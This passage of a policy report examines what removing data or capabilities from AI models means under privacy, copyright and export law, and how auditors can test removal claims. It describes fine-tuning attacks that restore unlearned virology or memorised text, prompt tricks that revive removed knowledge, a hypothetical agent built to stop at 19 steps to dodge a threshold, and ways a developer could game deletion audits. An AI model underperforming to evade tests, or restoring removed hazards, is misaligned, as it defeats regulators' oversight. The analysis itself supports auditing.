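| Rule | Nearest standard |
|---|---|
| GDPR erasure, on the Hamburg view | Non-disclosure by the service |
| GDPR erasure, with the EDPB's anonymity test | Non-disclosure even to people likely to obtain the weights |
| An order to retrain without the data | Indistinguishability |
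| Proposed EU rule on sensitive data | Removal or, if that is disproportionate, non-disclosure |
| California's deletion right | Non-disclosure by the AI system |
| FTC model deletion | Stricter than any of the three standards |

No rule in the table requires relearning resistance in its full sense, because privacy law protects people from those who don't have their data yet.

### A request about forty pages

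Suppose a Swedish swimming coach called Karin asks the developer of a hosted chatbot to erase her data, and the developer accepts that she has the right. She appears on 40 web pages in the chatbot's training data. Of these, 25 repeat a news story about a seizure she had at a competition, ten give results from her club, and five are posts she wrote on a patients' forum. The developer deletes all 40 from its stored dataset and must then decide what to do about the model.

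The developer could add a filter that blocks every reply containing Karin's full name. The filter could be working within hours, but the model's weights would stay the same. If a user asks which coach had a seizure at that competition, the model may still give her town, her club and her diagnosis, which is enough to identify her. The filter also blocks answers about other people with the same name, such as a dentist who wants new patients to find her. To run it, the developer has to keep Karin's name on a list of people who asked to be forgotten. To catch descriptions of her as well, the developer may need to keep her diagnosis there too.

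The developer could try to make the model unlearn the pages, which changes the weights and may make the model less likely to bring up the seizure under any description. But the developer could easily miss a copy, such as a blog post that retells the story without her surname, and some of the knowledge may survive unlearning, as it did in models that passed TOFU's test. In Karin's case the developer would have no retrained model for comparison, so it couldn't tell her with much confidence what was left. An unrelated update might also bring back some of what had been removed.

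Retraining the model without the 40 pages removes their influence on it. This is by far the most expensive option, and few regulators would think it proportionate for one person's request. Bogen and colleagues mention that a developer could handle many people's requests in one training run, although it might still have to retrain many times.

Even the retrained model may say things about Karin that she would want kept private. Suppose her brother has written publicly that their father had Huntington's disease. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If a user mentions that Karin is this man's sister, the model can work out her 50% risk, although it wasn't trained on any page about her. The EDPB accepts that personal data can include statistically inferred information, whether or not it is accurate. But the source here is her brother's account of his own family,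 and he has an interest in telling it. Removing Karin's pages doesn't prevent the inference, though a filter on the chatbot's replies might stop the chatbot from stating it.

A model can also make up claims about a person. In 2025, noyb brought a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children. Deleting pages from the training data can't reliably fix this, because the model invented the story. Retraining might produce a model that invents something else about him. noyb argued that a company can't meet its duties by hiding false information from users while still processing it internally, but it is hard to say what removing an invented story from the weights would involve.

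### Is it enough to keep the answer out?

EU law already accepts a form of suppression from search engines. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a person can require a search engine to leave certain pages out of the results for their name. The pages stay online, and other searches can still find them. A name filter on a chatbot works much the same way, so suppression can arguably sometimes satisfy the right to be forgotten.

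The analogy to search is weaker for a model's weights. In the search case, a newspaper owns the page and has its own right to publish it, and the search engine only directs people to it. A developer that trained a model on Karin's forum posts holds whatever the model retained and makes money from it. The newspaper's freedom of expression doesn't give the developer a reason to keep her diagnosis.

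The best argument for accepting suppression is that it helps the person soon and addresses more of the harm. Karin mainly wants strangers not to learn about her health. A good output check can prevent that within days, and it can also block details that the model infers or makes up about her. Retraining costs far more and does not address those details.

Hutson and colleagues object that privacy law also protects people's control over their information. If Karin's data keeps shaping the model, she has lost some of that control even if nobody ever sees her diagnosis. They also warn against accepting an incomplete technical fix in place of accountability. This is a serious concern when a company collected data unlawfully, since it could keep the benefit by adding a simple filter. It carries less weight when the company collected the data lawfully and the model retains only a trace that nobody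 can connect with Karin.

Suppression also has to work on roundabout questions, and much of the evidence on this is discouraging. A regulator that accepts suppression should therefore ask the developer to test whether people can get the information without using the person's name, and to repeat the test when the model changes.

For a hosted model, suppression seems acceptable as a first step if the developer also deletes the pages from its dataset and leaves them out of the next model's training. Hutson and colleagues recommend a similar combination, with light filters for everyday use and more exact methods for requests that carry legal weight. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request, which is enough time to set up a filter but not to train a large model. If the developer trains a new model from scratch every six months, Karin's pages stop influencing the current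 model within about that time. If it keeps building on the same base model for three years, she has little more than a filter protecting her during that time, and a regulator would have good reason to set a deadline.

With an open-weight model, a separate filter doesn't protect Karin, and retraining leaves the old copies in circulation. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company to tell recipients of personal data about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer could write to the businesses it knows are using the model, but it can't reach everyone who downloaded the weights. The developer's decision before publishing the weights therefore matters most for Karin.

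## What should a licence demand of a removal claim?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a government that wants control over an open-weight release has to act beforehand. It could require a licence, meaning permission from a public authority to release or export the model. A licence can also be a private contract, such as one that lets a developer train on a publisher's books or sets terms for using a model. Removal claims can matter in both settings. A regulator might allow a release because the developer says it has removed the model's knowledge of virology, and a publisher might drop a lawsuit because the developer says it has removed the publisher's books from the model.

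### Laws that count operations

The main European and American laws on advanced models don't require a licence to release one. They impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶.

Removing a capability doesn't lower this count and may raise it. The limit is also 10²⁶ in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, and the count includes any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, then removes virology by distilling the model into a damaged copy, which takes 60% as many operations as the original training. The total is 1.12 × 10²⁶, so the thorough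 removal might make the model subject to the law.

Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. But the Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so removing knowledge of one subject would rarely be enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The relearning attacks in published experiments used well under 1%, so someone could restore a removed capability without taking on those duties.

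SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new or substantially modified model. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The claim "This model cannot help with dangerous virology" could break that rule if the developer knew that an hour of fine-tuning would make the model helpful again. A developer that had tested only whether the model refused might reply that its statement was reasonable, and a court would have no statutory definition of removal to apply.

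New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. None of the three state laws includes a standard for removing a capability. An auditor can check whether a developer kept to its framework, but this check helps little if the framework doesn't define removal either.

The federal proposals so far leave the same gap. The draft Great American AI Act would require a report on each new or substantially modified model, including its risk assessments and safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the act's main duties borrow heavily from recent laws and would expire after three years. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess developers, but it would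 not license models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a new official would have to write the minimum requirements for those assessments and define "substantial modification". Those rules could include a standard for removal claims.

A bill in the previous US Congress proposed an office to oversee frontier models. Senators are now discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models, and a company could challenge such a block in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

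### Europe's code of practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to setting a relearning standard. Developers who sign it commit to safeguards that are robust enough for the way they release the model, including under adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. An open-weight developer therefore can't rely on refusals alone. But the code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

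Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page confirms that developers can rely on the chapter to comply with the AI Act. The signatories it lists include Amazon and Mistral, which publish weights, but not DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The code normally requires independent outside evaluation. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki describes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, judging by benchmark scores and features such as architecture. The developer of such a model may also not have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

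This comparison is risky when a capability has been removed. Suppose a developer unlearns virology from a strong model until its biology score matches that of an older model that passed every test. The two may look equally safe, but the unlearned one may gain far more ability from a little fine-tuning. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, a low score predicted which of two models would be easier to teach barely better than chance. A developer that relies on removal should have to compare the two models both before and after an attack.

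### Eighteen days under an export licence

In June 2026 the US government briefly required a licence for particular models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it needed case-by-case approval before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos or Fable models. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited a law on civilian technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

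The government gave no specific details of its concern (Deccan Chronicle, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). If so, the problem was non-disclosure in a hosted model, and the government could have named the kind of answer it wanted stopped and the failure rate it would accept.

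The Commerce Department lifted the requirement on 30 June. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards, and report malicious activity. These are promises about conduct and don't include a capability, a score or a test, so an outsider can't tell whether the models had become safer or the government had changed its mind.

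### China's draft list

According to 荣智慧 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the export controls China proposed in October 2026 would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten in capability. Removing virology knowledge from a model changes neither its size nor its training history, and would seldom move it out of the top ten.

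The draft also prohibits exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and used to provide services, and restricts exports of those trained on "important data". A developer might use unlearning to remove such data from a model, then ask to export it. But as 荣智慧 reports them, the conditions depend on what the model was trained on, so even perfect unlearning might not help, whereas retraining without the data clearly would.

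China's draft export controls define some entries by capability. They would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The entries on agents also set numerical thresholds. One applies to planning technology that can split a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. A developer could train an agent to give up after 19 steps to avoid the threshold, and the buyer could then train it to continue. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify how much retraining the agent undergoes before the test.

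AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using it through a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source release. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for releasing models openly. The open-source exemption makes sense for protecting trade secrets, since published weights are no longer secret, but it does little to stop anyone restoring a removed capability.

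### Do the weights contain a copy?

For copyright holders, the right standard depends partly on whether a model's weights legally count as a copy of a work. Courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025. If the weights do count as a copy, blocking the output leaves an infringing copy on the developer's servers.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. The court found that both holding memorised lyrics in the models and showing them to users infringed copyright (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covered preparing the training material, not training the model.

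The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models. The court thought it unnecessary to settle exactly how memorisation works. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that part of the evidence was that the models often gave each successive token of a memorised lyric a probability close to 100%. If a model gives every token 99%, it reproduces a 100-token verse in full about 37% of the time. Even at 50% per token, the chance is only about 8 in 10³¹.

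The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove data from a trained model, and suggests output filters and retraining future versions as possible responses. A filter would address the reproduction in ChatGPT's answers but not the storage, because the lyrics would still be in the weights.

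It is unclear whether unlearning would satisfy a licence that requires removal. If no prompt could produce a verse after unlearning, but fine-tuning the model on other songs brought it back, that would be good evidence that the model had held the verse all along, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments. If the verse came back only after training on the verse itself, that would be much weaker evidence of a stored copy.

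In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty dropped its training claims because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country, and the judge, Joanna Smith, held that it wasn't. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training and don't store the pictures.

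The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the rulings as a direct contradiction. They may contradict each other on the law, but the courts also found different facts. The Munich judges had whole lyrics produced in response to simple prompts, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion didn't store Getty's pictures at all. A British court that saw a model reproduce a novel might rule differently.

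Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes another passage from the London judgment, in which the judge appears to accept that an infringing copy need not still contain the work, provided it once did. A model that had memorised a novel might then still be an infringing copy after its developer had unlearned the novel perfectly. However, the judge considered each version of Stable Diffusion in its "final iteration", so a developer could argue that the unlearned weights are a new version that never contained the book. A developer who retrained the model without the novel wouldn't need that argument.

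*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point. The appeal was still pending in May 2026. If Getty wins, the downloadable version could infringe in the UK, but the version that runs on servers abroad presumably wouldn't, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Developers would then have a strong reason to remove pictures from open-weight models, and much less reason to remove them from models they host overseas.

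### What has to be destroyed

American courts have said less about weights. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case brought by authors, the judge considered whether the model might recite books but not whether its weights were copies, as Taylor Wessing's 2025 comparison notes. Settlements have done more to determine what companies must give up. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors requires it to destroy the book files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, but not its models. Under a November 2025 agreement with Warner Music, the music generator Suno is to retire its existing models once it launches new ones trained on licensed music. The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders also target whole models, and none of these arrangements depends on unlearning.

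A training-data contract can prevent many disputes by specifying what happens when the licence ends. Suppose a publisher licenses its archive to a developer for three years. If the contract only requires the developer to "remove the data" at the end, the publisher may expect a new model, while the developer may just delete its copy of the archive. They could instead agree that existing models stay in service for another year, that the developer won't train new ones on the archive, and that no model may reproduce more than a stated number of words from an article.

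Agreeing terms is harder when the developer never had permission to use the training data. If a company trained a model on a rival's reasoning traces, for example, a settlement would have to specify whether the company may keep the skill the model gained from them.

### Can a licence forbid people to put it back?

A developer that publishes weights can include terms that forbid users from restoring capabilities it removed. Meta's usage policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model family, bans attempts to intentionally get round safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta". DeepSeek published V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets people modify the model however they like.

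Such a ban is hard to enforce against the people it is most needed for. The developer can't see someone fine-tuning a model on their own computer. Someone who gets the weights from a file-sharing site may never have accepted the terms, so the developer would probably have to rely on copyright. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, because an algorithm, not a person, sets their values. Someone planning to make a pathogen is also unlikely to worry about being sued for breach of contract.

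The ban has more effect on companies, because a cloud provider or model-sharing site has a business to protect and will often take down a version that breaks the developer's terms. That could stop casual users who would download a ready-made version but wouldn't make one themselves. The regulator should treat this as a modest extra benefit and test the weights as if the ban didn't exist.

A licence that bans users from restoring a removed capability should ban only intentional restoration, because fine-tuning for harmless purposes can restore unlearned material by accident. It should also exempt testing, so that researchers can try to restore the capability to find out whether the developer removed it.

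### A condition for releasing weights

Suppose a regulator could license open-weight releases, and a developer applied to publish Model M, claiming to have removed its dangerous virology capabilities. The licence condition might read as follows, with invented figures.

1. The target is help with finding and correcting faults in experiments that make respiratory viruses spread more easily. The regulator measures it with 300 unpublished tasks. Model M must score below 50% after any attack within the budget in clause 3.
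2. The comparison is Model N, which the developer trains in the same way but without the listed virology papers, copies of them, or text that other models wrote from them. The developer registers the training data for N before testing starts. Model M must need at least 80% as many tokens as Model N to reach a score of 35%.
3. The attacker has $200,000 for computing, 500 million tokens of text including the listed papers, any training method, and web search.
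4. Two outside teams chosen by the regulator receive the weights of both models, the training code and the list of removed material for 60 days before release. They may try to restore the capability and may publish their results, apart from hazardous details.
5. The developer must pass a new test before publishing any new version, every 12 months, and within 30 days of the publication of an attack that halves the cost of restoring such a capability. If a version fails, the developer must stop distributing it and tell the companies it knows are hosting it.

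For a hosted model, clause 3 would instead give the attacker prompts, attached papers and as much fine-tuning as the service allows.

If the licence doesn't specify a target, the developer can pick an easy one, such as a low score on a multiple-choice test. The regulator can also refuse or withdraw permission without saying what would satisfy it. Anthropic had this problem in June, when the government's letter didn't specify a test for it to pass.

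The 50% limit determines whether the release is acceptable, but a weak model could meet it even if the developer had removed nothing. Without Model N, the developer could claim that its removal method had worked and use it on a much stronger model, where it would fail. Training N at full size might double the developer's costs, so the regulator could accept two smaller models, one treated like M and the other trained like N, if the licence records the substitution.

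If a claim doesn't state the attacker's budget, two honest testers can reach opposite results on the same model. Every model fails if the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could train a new one from scratch.

If the licence doesn't guarantee access, the developer may offer the testers only a chat window. The testers could then report the model's outputs, but they couldn't carry out the attack in clause 3 or compare M with N. They might also break the developer's terms of use by trying to restore the capability, which is why clause 4 gives them permission.

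If a licence set no date or event for a new test, a developer could keep citing an old result after updating the model, or after someone published a much cheaper attack. For open weights, clause 5 comes too late for the copies people already have, so the first test needs a margin. If the price of computing halves every year, $200,000 will buy as much in three years as $1.6 million buys today, so a regulator that wants three years of protection should test with $1.6 million before the release.

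## Can an auditor confirm removal by testing the model?

An auditor can refute a removal claim with one counterexample, such as a prompt that gets the model to write a virology protocol or an hour of fine-tuning that restores the skill. Supporting a claim is harder, because the auditor has to argue from tests that found nothing. How strongly those tests support the claim depends on what the developer lets the auditor do.

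*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of access. Evaluators with black-box access send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, or permission to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes all the activations and permission to train the model towards any objective. To test some removal claims, an auditor also needs a never-trained model, which the paper doesn't list.

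| What the auditor gets | Non-disclosure | Indistinguishability | Relearning resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Can refute, and can support for similar prompts | Can sometimes refute | No evidence |
| Prompts and token probabilities | Same, with fewer prompts | Can refute more often | No evidence |
| A fine-tuning service | Can also test fine-tuned versions | Can refute if hidden facts return | Can refute, and can support within the service's limits |
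| Full weights | Can refute with stronger searches | Can refute | Can refute, and can support weakly |
| Weights and a never-trained model | Same as with full weights | Can refute, and can support on the tests run | Can also estimate the relearning ratio |

A leak counts against indistinguishability only if a never-trained model would be very unlikely to give the same answer.

### No leaks in 3,000 prompts

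Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 independent prompts and none of the replies reveals the target. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3,000.

That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. For n prompts without a leak, the limit is roughly 3/n.

A limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 leaks in a million queries. That may be tolerable for song lyrics, but not for pathogen protocols. The auditor would need about three million prompts without a leak to lower the limit to one in a million. A single leak in the original 3,000 prompts would raise the limit only to about 0.16%, but it would disprove a claim that the model never reveals the target.

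The prompts also have to be independent. An auditor might write 300 questions and reword each one ten times. If the rewordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 300 prompts than to 3,000, and the limit is about 1%. Missed leaks also raise the limit. If the marking program misses three leaks in ten, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.14%.

The limit holds only for prompts like those in the sample. An auditor who samples ordinary customer traffic learns how often ordinary customers will see a leak, but someone who wants a protocol will send different prompts. The auditor can also hire people to attack the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend this kind of testing because it looks for unexpected failures instead of working through a checklist. Such testing will probably find more leaks than random sampling, but if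 it finds none, the auditor can't turn that result into a percentage, because the attackers didn't choose their prompts at random.

### What token probabilities add

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a forbidden passage. An auditor who can only read replies would need about three million tries to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. If the service reports the probability of text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can calculate the passage's probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This covers only that exact wording, so the auditor should also check paraphrases.

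The probabilities seem to reveal more in some studies than in others. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods on three model families. Accuracy measured from the replies correlated strongly with accuracy measured from the probabilities, so changes in how the models formatted their answers generally weren't concealing knowledge. But in the study of 23 checkpoints that had unlearned hacking, the probabilities exposed knowledge that the multiple-choice letters didn't show.

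The eight-method study also shows that good results on prompts can mislead. One method, ELM, failed when the testers added Hindi filler text to the questions, and accuracy returned to 57.3%. RMU resisted prompts of this kind well, but a little fine-tuning undoes it. An auditor who could only send prompts might have reported RMU as a success.

### Testing through a fine-tuning service

An auditor with access to a fine-tuning service can begin to test how well the model resists relearning. They can also run Deeb and Roger's test, which trains the model on some of the removed facts and checks whether others come back. Even ordinary training data can be informative, because Marosi and Antal found that it revived a skill in models that had unlearned it but not in models that had never received the training signal.

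If these attacks fail, the result applies only to that service. The developer may have kept the auditor from choosing the optimizer, capped the size of each weight change or rejected some of the auditor's data. Those restrictions don't matter for a hosted model if customers face the same ones, but they are a serious problem if the developer plans to publish the weights, because an attacker could then train the model without them.

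### What a failed attack shows

If an attack restores the capability with effort c, the minimum effort needed to restore it is at most c. A better attack can only lower this upper bound. If an attack fails after effort b, the auditor knows that this attack needs more than b, but another attack might need much less.

If 20 randomly chosen prompts reveal nothing, the leak rate for such prompts is probably below 14%. Failed relearning attacks don't support a similar limit on the share of attacks that would work, however many fail, because the auditor didn't choose them at random from all possible attacks. Even if at most 14% of attacks would work, an attacker needs only one of them.

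The relearning ratio is also uncertain because the auditor divides one upper bound on the tokens needed by another. Suppose the most efficient attacks found need 3 million tokens on the unlearned model and 25 million on the never-trained one, a ratio of 0.12. If someone later teaches the never-trained model with 4 million tokens, using a method that doesn't help with the unlearned one, the ratio rises to 0.75. A successful attack can disprove a claim that relearning takes at least a certain number of tokens, but a measured ratio could be too high or too low. Trying the same wide range of attacks on both models makes a large error less likely.

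### Safes and ciphers

Safe makers have the same difficulty, because nobody can show that a safe is impossible to open. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company, rates a safe TL-30 if its door resists expert testers for 30 minutes. The testers have the design drawings and common hand and power tools, and only the time the tools are working counts. The rating doesn't cover a thief who has an hour or explosives.

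An auditor can report a relearning test in the same way, by naming the attacks, the budget and the model version, and stating that no attack succeeded. Readers may still take this as a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise less. A relearning rating would also go out of date faster than a safe's, because training methods improve much faster than drills.

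Cryptographers can't prove that the ciphers in common use are secure either. They publish a design, invite everyone to attack it and treat years of failed attacks by skilled people as evidence that it is secure. This evidence is sometimes misleading. SIKE, an encryption scheme, had been under public review since 2017 in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. In 2022, two researchers broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

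Ciphers have a far larger margin of safety than any removal method has. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try every 128-bit key, so even an attack a thousand times faster would take ten billion years. If the best known attack on a model costs $200,000, one that is ten times as efficient costs $20,000, which many more people can afford. A new model has also usually been tested for weeks rather than years.

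### Measuring what is left inside

Full weights let the auditor look for surviving information directly. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. They run the same text through both models and train a simple classifier on each model's final hidden layer to predict whether the text belongs to the forget set. They also require the two classifiers to agree as far as possible. What both can still predict is the "residual knowledge", and what only the classifier on the original model can predict is the "unlearned knowledge":

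information in the original model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

They measure both in bits. If half of the texts come from the forget set, one bit is enough to classify every text correctly.

The study tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results for the Llama model were as follows.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge, bits |
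|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the data | 1.00 | 0.002 |

On an evenly split set, 0.41 bits corresponds to a classifier being right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits to about 67%, and 0.002 bits to about 53%. The retrained model's figure suggests that the classifiers can't identify the forget set from the style of the text alone.

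Goel and colleagues found that models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack. Their measure of residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. Their audit can also flag individual questions. For a question about the writing style of the invented author Xin Lee Williams, the classifiers gave a 92% probability that it came from the forget set before unlearning and 85% after, so unlearning had apparently changed little. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's popular book, the probability fell from 95% to 17%.

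The estimate of residual knowledge is a lower bound, so a high figure is good evidence against removal, but a low one doesn't confirm it. For example, RMU had the lowest estimate of the five unlearning methods, but it leaked more often than the others in Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the same benchmark. The classifiers may have been unable to detect knowledge in RMU's scrambled activations.

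The estimates are also rough. The two kinds of knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, which is presumably the same for every method, but for Llama they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU.

An auditor could examine the model's weights instead of its activations. Hong, Yu and colleagues do this in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They translate parts of the weights into the words those parts make more probable, and look for parts that encode the concept the model was supposed to lose. In principle, this check could find knowledge that never shows up in the activations on the auditor's prompts.

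### A changed model may still have the knowledge

Some audits test only whether unlearning changed anything inside the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) developed one for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, because tests of outputs alone can mislead. Their auditor runs the original and unlearned models on the forgotten images and an equal number of retained images, then compares the activations. The auditor measures which units are active, how far each image's representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same, and how closely it still resembles those of other images with the same label.

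The auditor then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. The model passes if at least two of the four measures changed more for the forgotten images than chance would explain. The test was correct in 98.9% of cases when the request was to remove a whole class of images and in 94.9% when it was to remove individual images.

The audit is good evidence that a developer did something about the data it was asked to remove. It is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a method like RMU greatly changes the model's activations on the targeted material but leaves much of the knowledge recoverable.

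Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want developers to give users evidence of deletion based on a different comparison. For each answer, the developer computes

G = average over tokens of [log p₀ − log p_u],

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives a token and p_u is the probability from the unlearned model. If G is large for a user's data and near zero for retained data, the developer can show that unlearning affected that user's data in particular. Eight of eleven methods passed this test on TOFU, but none of the eleven also forgot well, kept its other abilities and avoided showing outsiders signs of the deletion.

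Tiwary and colleagues respond by training the model to produce the gap. They aim for a G of at least 6 on the forget set, which makes a typical token of the forgotten answer about 400 times less probable. But a developer can train a model to pass the test whether or not the knowledge is gone. In their full system, the original model still writes the first draft of every reply, and the system rejects drafts with a large G. The user would get convincing evidence of deletion even though the service still runs the model trained on her data.

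Both audits need the original model, which still has what the developer promised to remove. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing token probabilities from before and after unlearning, even when the developer retrained the model from scratch. Developers therefore have good reason to show both versions to an auditor but not to the public.

### Traces that unlearning leaves

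If unlearning leaves a recognisable mark, the model differs from one that never saw the data. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell unlearned models from the originals, using either the model's text or its internal activations. They studied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with hazardous questions from WMDP and questions unrelated to the forgotten material from MMLU. In many of their experiments, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even on the unrelated questions. The marks were especially clear in the activations.

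Unlearning was generally easier to detect in larger models. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an accuracy of 95.8% for the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B, 78.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and 53.7% for Zephyr-7B. Guessing would get 50%, so the traces of unlearning are easy to miss in some models.

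Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the models it flags if few models have been through unlearning. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, both on models that have been through unlearning and on models that haven't, and an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which 50 have. The classifier will flag 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of its flags will be correct.

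If a developer admits to unlearning and claims only that the model won't disclose the information, such traces do little to undermine that claim, but they could help an attacker decide what to look for. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that someone may be able to work out what a model unlearned even when they can't retrieve it. The fact that a hospital's model unlearned a patient's record may itself be sensitive.

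The absence of such signs doesn't prove removal. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue this about membership inference. Unlearning can push an example's activations outside the regions where those of training and unseen examples normally lie, so a test trained to separate those two kinds may wrongly classify the example as unseen. They propose estimating how closely the forgotten examples resemble a mixture of the two kinds, which saves the auditor from training dozens of extra models. But if the forgotten examples lie outside both regions, a mixture doesn't describe them well either.

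### Testing the procedure instead of the model

An auditor with a reference model that was never trained on the relevant data can compare it directly with the unlearned model on outputs, activations and the amount of training needed to relearn the capability. Naderloui and colleagues argue that querying the unlearned model alone cannot show how closely it matches a retrained one, and they assume that an honest developer makes the comparison. An outside auditor therefore has to trust the developer's account of what data went into the reference model, or train one independently.

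Indistinguishability is formally defined as a property of an unlearning procedure, so an auditor can't test it with a single pair of models. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) run the whole procedure repeatedly. They set aside several batches of data. In each run, they pick half of the batches at random, train a model on those and the retained data, and then unlearn the chosen batches. The auditor sees only the unlearned model and has to guess which batches it was trained on, but may pass on the hardest ones.

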